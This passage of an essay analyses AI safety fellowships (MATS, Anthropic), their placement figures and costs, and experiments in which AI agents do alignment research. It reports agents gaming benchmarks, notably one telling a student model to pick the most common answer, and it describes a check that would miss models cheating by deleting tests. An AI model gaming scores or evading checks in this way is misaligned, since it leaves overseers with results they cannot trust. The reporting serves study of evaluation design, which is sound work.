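The last two responses are for people who are already senior. In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a residency of six to 24 months, for up to 30 researchers a year. One track is for experienced people from neighbouring fields who need time to build a record in safety, another is for independent researchers who want a two-year staff post instead of a doctorate, and a third is for people founding a new research agenda or organisation. Salaries range from $155,000 to $285,000. Teichman's study for MATS had suggested that people who set research agendas, whom the residency will fund, may be worth more to the field than additional people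 working on existing agendas.

If each of 30 residents went on to guide three juniors, every year's intake would add 90 supervised places to the field. But MATS promises residents independence and time for their own research, and doesn't mention any duty to teach, so how much the residency relieves the shortage will depend on how many residents later take on juniors.

Anthropic's residency is much shorter, from six weeks to six months. Larkin describes it as a paid research placement for established technical leaders, with applications closing on 22 November. It could bring in people who have already run teams and mainly need to learn the subject. Six weeks seems long enough for them to find out whether they like the work, but too short to develop the judgement about alignment projects that juniors need from a supervisor.

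### What employers asked for

Teichman's interviewees had their own suggestions for fellowships, and the programmes have followed some much more closely than others.

Employers wanted to observe people for longer. They told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Programmes have done more to meet this request than any other from employers. Astra lasts five months, and a MATS fellow with a full extension has worked under observation for more than a year.

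Some employers also wanted the opposite, four-week work trials that would produce little research but let them screen four or five times as many candidates. The two requests are compatible, because a team needs to know both which candidates merit a longer look and which it can trust to work alone.

A rough calculation shows when the short trial would be better. Suppose a team has ten places for 12 weeks and wants to hire the best fellow. It could use the same desks to try out 30 people for four weeks each. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of ten people is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 is 2.04 above it. A team can't see ability directly. If its judgements have a correlation of r with true ability, the person it picks will on average be only r times as far above the mean. The short trials therefore win if

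r(4 weeks) / r(12 weeks) > 1.54 / 2.04 ≈ 0.75.

If 12 weeks of observation gives a correlation of 0.8, four weeks has to give at least 0.6. With four or five times as many candidates, the four-week correlation needs to be only about 0.7 times the 12-week one. This assumes the extra 20 candidates are as promising as the first ten, which they won't be if the programme already ranks applicants well. But programmes don't seem to do that very well, so observing more candidates for less time would be worth trying. None of the five programmes in the table does this. Nanda has come about as close as anyone, by training 30 people for a month and taking ten of them.

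The third request was for a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers thought this could remove much of the guesswork from hiring. MATS already asks mentors to rate fellows on several qualities, and its analysis found that a single factor explains 60–70% of the variation in those ratings. A mentor who thinks well of a fellow tends to rate them higher on everything, so five separate scores may give an employer little more information than a single overall score.

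A more useful form might ask mentors to describe what happened rather than give marks. Readers could easily tell "She chose the last two experiments without my help, and one of them changed the project" from "he writes excellent code from a clear plan". Mentors would also have to be willing to write something unflattering about a person they like, knowing that it could keep that person from getting a job.

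Fellowships have given the least attention to practice in production codebases, and fellows still usually produce a paper. Anthropic is best placed to offer this practice because it has the codebase, yet it asks fellows to aim for public outputs. An outsider could do very well as an Anthropic fellow and still be no closer to getting an implementation job.

### Where graduates go

In May 2026, MATS reported that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. Alumni had founded more than 30 initiatives, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the theory group Timaeus. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, says in a testimonial quoted by Kidd that the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

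MATS now says 75% of everyone who finished before 2026 is still in the field, down from 80% of those who finished before 2025. Only the 2025 graduates are new to the calculation. An earlier MATS call for applications said the 80% included more than 200 people at named laboratories and institutes, so at least 250 alumni must have finished before 2025. Kidd put the total at 446 by the end of 2025. If 80% of the older group were still in the field, then at most about 69% of the 2025 graduates were.

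Some of those graduates may still be finishing degrees, and others may not have found a job yet. But the figures are also consistent with a job market that is filling up. MATS could settle this by publishing the share of each cohort working in the field one year after finishing.

"Working in AI safety or security" is also a broad category. It can cover policy and cybersecurity as well as misalignment research.

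Anthropic says more than 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, and more than 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on safety. Built In reported in June that between 25% and 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts had received an offer. These rates are very high for a company that rejects nearly all applicants, and they suggest that watching someone work for four months changes an employer's mind. In a copy of an undated job listing, Anthropic says that most of the new hires on its Alignment Science team had recently come through this and similar programmes. If so, a fellowship is now the main way to join one of the largest misalignment teams, and a good engineer who can't leave a job for four months is at a disadvantage.

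*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions a survey of several other programmes that also found about 80%, but its author expects the true share across all fellowships to be lower, especially for short or remote ones.

MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies, but it warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. Its report is inconsistent about the share working at safety organisations, which is 50% to 80% or more in the summary but between 83% and 100% for every cohort in the table. Increased skill was the most common answer about what helped, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21).

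Taken together, alumni credited learning to do better research less than half as often as being known and vouched for. Training adds to the field by raising the number of people who can do the work, whereas a reference mostly changes who gets the job. A reference also helps the field if a team would otherwise have left the post empty.

### What would have happened without the fellowship

A placement rate of 75–80% shows that MATS graduates do well, but not how much of their success is due to MATS. MATS selects for research skill and interest in AI safety, and many people with both would have entered the field without it, perhaps a year later or through another fellowship.

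The cost of adding one person to the field depends heavily on how many. Kidd put the cost of each extra MATS fellow at $40,800, before the latest rise in the stipend. If 80% of fellows end up in the field and a share b would have done so anyway, each additional person costs

$40,800 / (0.8 − b).

The result is $102,000 if b is 40%, which is well below one year of an engineer's salary at Anthropic, and $408,000 if b is 70%. Nobody knows which value of b is closer to the truth, and the formula doesn't count any improvement in people who would have joined anyway.

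The 63 applicants whom mentors ranked in summer 2026 but who were waitlisted would be a much better comparison group for fellows than all rejected applicants, most of whom were weaker candidates to start with. The waitlisted applicants had passed the same screens as the fellows, and a mentor had been willing to take them. But they ranked lower on average, and some may have got in after others withdrew.

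Better still, MATS could draw lots for the last 20 places in each cohort among the 40 closest cases. After three cohorts, the lottery would have admitted 60 people and turned away 60. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second were in the field two years later, the difference would be 20 percentage points, give or take 16. That would show that the fellowship made a difference, but MATS would need more cohorts to tell how large a difference. MATS would lose little by using a lottery, since first ratings barely separate close cases.

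Many applicants who lost the lottery would go to Astra or Anthropic, or get into MATS on their next attempt, which MATS says happens routinely. The lottery would then measure how much more MATS helps applicants than their next best option would. A donor choosing between fellowships would want to know that, but the result could make fellowships as a whole look less useful than they are.

### Whether there are too many graduates

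*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, like Kairos and Constellation, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from research fellowships in 2026. That is three or four graduates for every technical researcher the field was thought to have in 2025. Critics conclude that fellowships are producing more junior researchers than teams can take on, and Teichman's interviewees said much the same.

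If those 620 staff grew by a third in a year and one in ten left, about 270 jobs would open, or one for every seven to nine graduates. Even if the true number of staff were twice as high, there would be only one job for about every four graduates.

That makes the problem look worse than it is. Someone who does SPAR, then LASR Labs, then MATS within a year is counted three times. Many part-time fellows are students who won't look for a job for another year or two, and some graduates go into policy or academic research. Most MATS graduates do find work in the field, so the criticism doesn't fit the most selective programme well. It is probably fairer for short, remote programmes that add little to a CV.

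But there are signs that even the strongest graduates have trouble getting hired. MATS designed its residency partly for alumni "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab". Visas or contracts with a previous employer may be holding them back, but the teams that would like to hire them may also have no vacancies. The possible fall in placement among 2025 graduates is another sign of difficulty.

The programmes' best reply is that some graduates create jobs. If each of the 30 or so initiatives founded by MATS alumni employed ten people, that would be 300 jobs, about as many as the alumni now working in the field. On that view, fellowships look wasteful only if jobs at new organisations are left out. The new track for founders is meant to help more graduates start organisations. These organisations also need money and someone able to lead the research. Nobody has published how many of the 30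 have grown to ten people.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives a second reply, which is that the field needs a different mix of programmes, regardless of how many people graduate from them. It argues that new programmes would still be worth starting if they aimed at senior people or filled particular gaps. The residencies fit that advice, but another 12-week fellowship for people just out of university would fit only if its organisers had found mentors whom nobody else was using.

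MATS also argues that it is building the capacity to absorb people later. Teichman wrote at the end of his study that the priority was to develop researchers who can work with increasing autonomy and "eventually mentor others". If enough of today's surplus juniors become supervisors, the charge of oversupply is much weaker.

### How many graduates now mentor others

The number of alumni who supervise research is therefore the most useful outcome a fellowship could report, and none of the figures above include it. Alumni co-founded Apollo, and some of its staff now mentor at MATS, but those mentors are not necessarily alumni.

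If one in five of the 446 people who had finished by the end of 2025 now supervised juniors, there would be about 90 supervisors, nearly as many as the mentors MATS had in summer 2026. If only one in 20 did, there would be about 22, and the number of supervisors would grow far more slowly than the number of people who need them.

A reasonable low-end guess is that one in ten MATS alumni supervise researchers. Ten per cent of the older alumni have co-founded a start-up, and most people who run a research organisation have to supervise somebody. Some founders will be managing staff who aren't researchers, but other alumni must be leading small teams at companies and institutes without having founded anything. The share is presumably lower for less selective programmes.

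MATS could get a better answer in an afternoon by checking its list of mentors against its list of alumni. That would miss alumni who supervise only colleagues, so it should also ask alumni how many people's research they currently direct. The answers would be most informative for those who finished by 2023. More than a quarter of the 630 people who have been through the programme joined in 2026, and hardly any of them are likely to supervise anyone yet.

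## Whether AI systems change which skills are scarce

A junior who joins a misalignment team in 2026 may take three years to become a supervisor, and by then AI systems may do much of the work that juniors now learn from. AI agents already write code and run experiments with little help. Some argue that if this work no longer takes much staff time, a team will be limited by how well it chooses projects and checks results, and will need fewer people to carry out the projects.

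Suppose a coding project takes 100 hours of people's time. A senior researcher spends 25 hours choosing the question, designing the comparison and checking the results, and engineers spend 75 hours building and running the experiments. At that ratio, one senior researcher can keep three engineers busy. If agents cut the engineers' time to 7.5 hours, one engineer can support three senior researchers.

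In general, if judgement takes up a share j of the work and execution becomes s times faster, the team works

1 / (j + (1 − j)/s)

times as fast. With j = 0.25 and s = 10, that is about three times. Even if execution took no time at all, the team would work only four times as fast, because each project would still need its 25 hours of judgement. But this assumes that AI systems can't do the judging. If they can also design the comparison and spot a suspicious result, the 25 hours shrink too, and experienced researchers become less scarce.

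### What employers expected

Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected conceptual researchers to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over day-to-day experiments. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution over the next two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years.

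They had noticed that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors. Seniors can tell when an agent has designed a program badly and tell it what to fix. Juniors tend to accept whatever runs, and somebody has to rewrite it later. In the coding project, an agent might write a hidden check that compares only test files that exist both before and after the run. The check would work without errors but miss every model that cheats by deleting a test. An engineer who has made that mistake before will ask about deleted files, while a newcomer may just report that cheating is rare.

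This is plausible, but it is based on interview impressions rather than measurements, and better tools might help juniors most by catching such mistakes for them. Asked later about the 2024 forecasts, Teichman said that AI companies still wanted experimentalists but expected AI to replace most of their skills within a few years. The companies were looking for people who were both experimentalists and conceptual researchers, or at least for experimentalists "with extreme research taste", but few people fit either description.

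Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a similar reason for his company's hiring. He told the magazine Reason that Anthropic was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The Decoder quoted this remark under a headline that goes further than he did, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. The contents list of another interview with Clark, The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, includes a "barbell effect on hiring", which suggests demand for people at both ends of the experience range. Clark was also describing the whole company, and its alignment team has recently hired mostly through fellowships, which are open to people without a research record.

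### Research with a score to improve

Anthropic has run two large experiments on whether AI agents can do alignment research by themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the one from April, on weak-to-strong supervision. In this task a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The score is

(S − W) / (C − W)

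where W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and C is what the student could reach if it learned from correct answers. If W were 60% and C were 80%, a student that reached 64.6% would score 0.23, and one that reached 79.4% would score 0.97.

In an experiment described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 0.97 in five days by proposing and testing their own methods and sharing results and code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues put the cost of the agents' 800 hours of work at about $18,000.

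If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they worked 112 hours in total, and the agents had about seven times as long. Those 112 hours would have cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its later experiment, which is nearly as much as the agents cost. The researchers also only tuned existing methods. The result is good evidence that spending money on agents can produce a higher score, but weaker evidence that agents have better ideas than people.

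The agents' best method also worked on mathematics (0.94), but less well on code (0.47). Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse at code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but also say that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

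Some agents gamed the task. On mathematics problems, one ignored the teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer, because it was usually right. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of easily produced ideas might make up for a lack of taste, so evaluation could become the bottleneck in alignment research. If so, teams would need fewer people who can guess which idea will work and more who can design tests that agents can't game.

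The August experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. An AI monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size.

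For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to devise methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers' figure is the average of six people's proposals, while the agents' figure is an average of the best results from several runs. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead.

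Even that comparison is biased towards the agents. They saw a score after every attempt and made about 150 attempts at each failure, while the researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it. Picking the best of many noisy scores also overstates how good the top method is. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. Anthropic therefore treats the result "less as a direct comparison" than as support for a division of labour, in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

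Another result from the experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that research taste is the scarce skill. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. The agents could abandon the researcher's idea if they found a better one, and all of them had read the same literature survey. Still, an experienced researcher's advice about where to start made no measurable difference on problems like these.

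Production work may change too. In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. This closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The 65% figure may be too high, because the trial used the same kind of audit to guide the work and to judge it. But if the result holds up, agents could take over some of the implementation work that companies' own engineers now do.

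The August results also show why someone has to check more than the score. The evaluation rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but with only 200 test prompts for instruction-following, it could miss a drop of around ten points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten reported runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass by itself, but all ten are unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues noticed the pattern because they looked at the runs together.

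### Questions without a score

In both experiments, people had already made most of the decisions that call for taste. They chose the problem, decided how to measure success, and kept some data hidden to catch false progress. The agents could then try hundreds of ideas because they quickly got a score for each one. Nobody has such a score for whether a far more capable model will behave well over months of unobserved work. An agent that optimizes for a bad substitute may produce convincing results that don't show whether the model will behave well.

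*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested an intermediate case, in which the problem and the score are fixed but somebody has to design the experiments. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent built and ran it. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. On the other seven, it used computing time on average about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. This is a fairer comparison than Anthropic's in August, because the experts also saw their results and could try again.

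Jaffe and Sherburn then withheld the scoring method from two older models on four of the tasks, and the models' efficiency roughly halved. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts might have struggled just as much, since they never tried the harder version. The models were also less careful with evidence than the experts. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied from one run to the next, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

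AI models do worse at choosing between research proposals. Baig and colleagues found that the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs in TASTE, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models at other tasks, scored close to 50%.

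Of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 got 69% right. If its overall score was 60%, it got only about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but a research lead faces this kind of choice once the team has settled on a problem. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. They ran the test in August, before Opus 5.5 came out, so the gap may already be smaller.

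Whole projects are harder still for AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question, from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables is receiving unexpected data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and access to processors for experiments.

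The agents did all the engineering without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own, but the researchers gave the two finished papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents struggled once their first ideas failed. In the project on tables, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, based on small tests, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected its drafts, and the agent added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half their AI budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues blame poor judgement about what is worth publishing, a lack of creativity when a design fails, reluctance to abandon dead ends, bad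 use of time and money, and a tendency to lose track of instructions. When they repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same problems, although that agent ran out of money after two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections.

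Newer models still seem better at producing ideas than at choosing among them. *rTaste* (Kanke, October 2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, propose 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers and rank them before other agents ran them. AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. But Kanke found no evidence that the experiment a model ranked first was better than the one it wrote down first. The auditors were language models too, so their own taste may be poor.

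*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish in 2026. The proposals matched the published ideas at only about 18% of the human level. Models found the right topics far more easily than the concrete approaches people took. Experts who reviewed a selection without knowing who had written what gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, which is some evidence that these weren't just ahead of their time. The papers were about machine learning in general rather than safety.

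### What this could do to hiring

If AI makes research easier to carry out, supervisors could become even scarcer, because they would have more to check. The agents in the August experiment proposed 1,601 methods, and spending half an hour reading about each would take about 20 weeks of full-time work. Benchmarks made this unnecessary by ranking the methods, but on an open question an experienced person would have to do much of the sorting. Such a team would hire senior researchers first, and would hire beginners only if those beginners could check results reliably.

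Clark's remark fits this outcome, as does a METR assessment, cited by Kanke, that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. Better evidence would come from teams' own records. If supervision is becoming scarcer, senior researchers should be spending more of their week reviewing agents' work, and the backlog of finished but unread experiments should be growing. Adding a senior researcher should also increase the number of results that replicate, while adding agents should not.

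AI systems could instead take over part of the supervision. MATS already uses a language model to screen and grade applications. In the case studies, AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts did, and a junior could request such a review at any time without taking up a mentor's time. But the AI reviewers mixed fatal objections with trivial ones, and much of a mentor's value lies in saying which objections matter. The AI reviewers also nearly always rejected what they read, and since both papers were bad, it is unclear whether they would have recognised a good one.

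This could change quickly. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though their final results have taken about 14.6 months to double. A model that matched the 77% human figure on new pairs of safety proposals would be convincing evidence of a change, especially if the proposals in each pair answered the same question. A fellowship could also test this by giving half its fellows weekly meetings with a mentor, and the other half AI feedback with one meeting a month. If reviewers who didn't know which group the work came from found the two groups' research equally good, each mentor could take on several times as many fellows. To select fellows, an AI system would have to predict how they perform later, and the information MATS collects from applicants predicts this poorly.

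Finally, juniors may lose the routine work through which they learned judgement. They could learn by running a mentor's experiments because this also helped the mentor. In the August experiment, an agent cost about $4 an hour, so a busy mentor has less reason to give the same work to a beginner. Each employer may sensibly hire experienced people and leave the training to others, until there are too few experienced people to hire. In the earlier model of supervisor supply, halving the share of juniors who become supervisors nearly doubles the time it takes for the number of supervisors to double.

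But people may be able to learn judgement without doing the routine work. Nanda thinks they develop taste by making decisions and seeing how they turn out. A junior who directs agents might see the results of ten experiments in a day instead of two, and so learn faster. The experts in *TasteVal* worked this way, designing experiments without touching the code. They had already learned their trade, though, and someone who has never written a faulty check may not think to ask about deleted files.

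A fellowship could test this as well. Half the fellows would write their own code for the first month while the other half directed agents. Everyone would then look for faults planted in finished experiments. With 30 fellows in each group and 20 faults, the test would probably detect a difference of 15 percentage points. If the fellows who had written code found more faults, programmes would have a reason to keep some hand coding even when an agent could do it faster. Otherwise, juniors could safely skip much of it.

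Anthropic and OpenAI still take newcomers through their fellowships. The number of fellows could stay high even as the work teaches them less, so it would be useful to track how many of them lead projects a few years later. A team that stops training beginners in 2026 will save senior researchers' time immediately, but it won't notice the loss of future supervisors until about 2029, when those beginners would have been ready to supervise others.
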